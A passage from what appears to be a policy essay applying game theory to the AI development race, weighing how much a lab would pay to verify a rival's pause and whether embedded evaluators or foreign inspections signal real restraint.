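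A rival's verified pause would be a more direct test. The closest example so far is the suspension of Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026. OpenAI did not hold back in response, and delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 only because officials intervened. But Anthropic could still do research while it was barred from offering the models, so OpenAI had no reason to think its rival had left the race.

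How much a player would pay to verify its rival's choice could also distinguish the two games. In the simplest model, suppose a player thinks its rival is equally likely to race or hold back. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, the player's best choice without further information is to hold back, with an expected payoff of −13. If it could find out what the rival had chosen, it would make the same choice, for an expected payoff of −9. The information is therefore worth 4, or 40% of the prize. At a 5% risk, the information is worth nothing, because the player would race whatever it learned.

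This test is less clear when players can respond to each other over time. A player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may also pay for monitoring, because it must detect cheating to retaliate. Governments also have other reasons to watch their rivals, such as stealing technology.

Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators is a small step of this kind. It lets outsiders check Anthropic, which could reassure rivals that want to hold back but are afraid to do so alone. But a team of evaluators is cheap for a company that spends about $19 billion a year on research, and the evaluators check its safety practices, not whether it has paused. It would be stronger evidence if a company accepted a verifiable delay that hurt its business while its rivals were free to continue, or if a government paid for inspections abroad and allowed equally intrusive ones at home.
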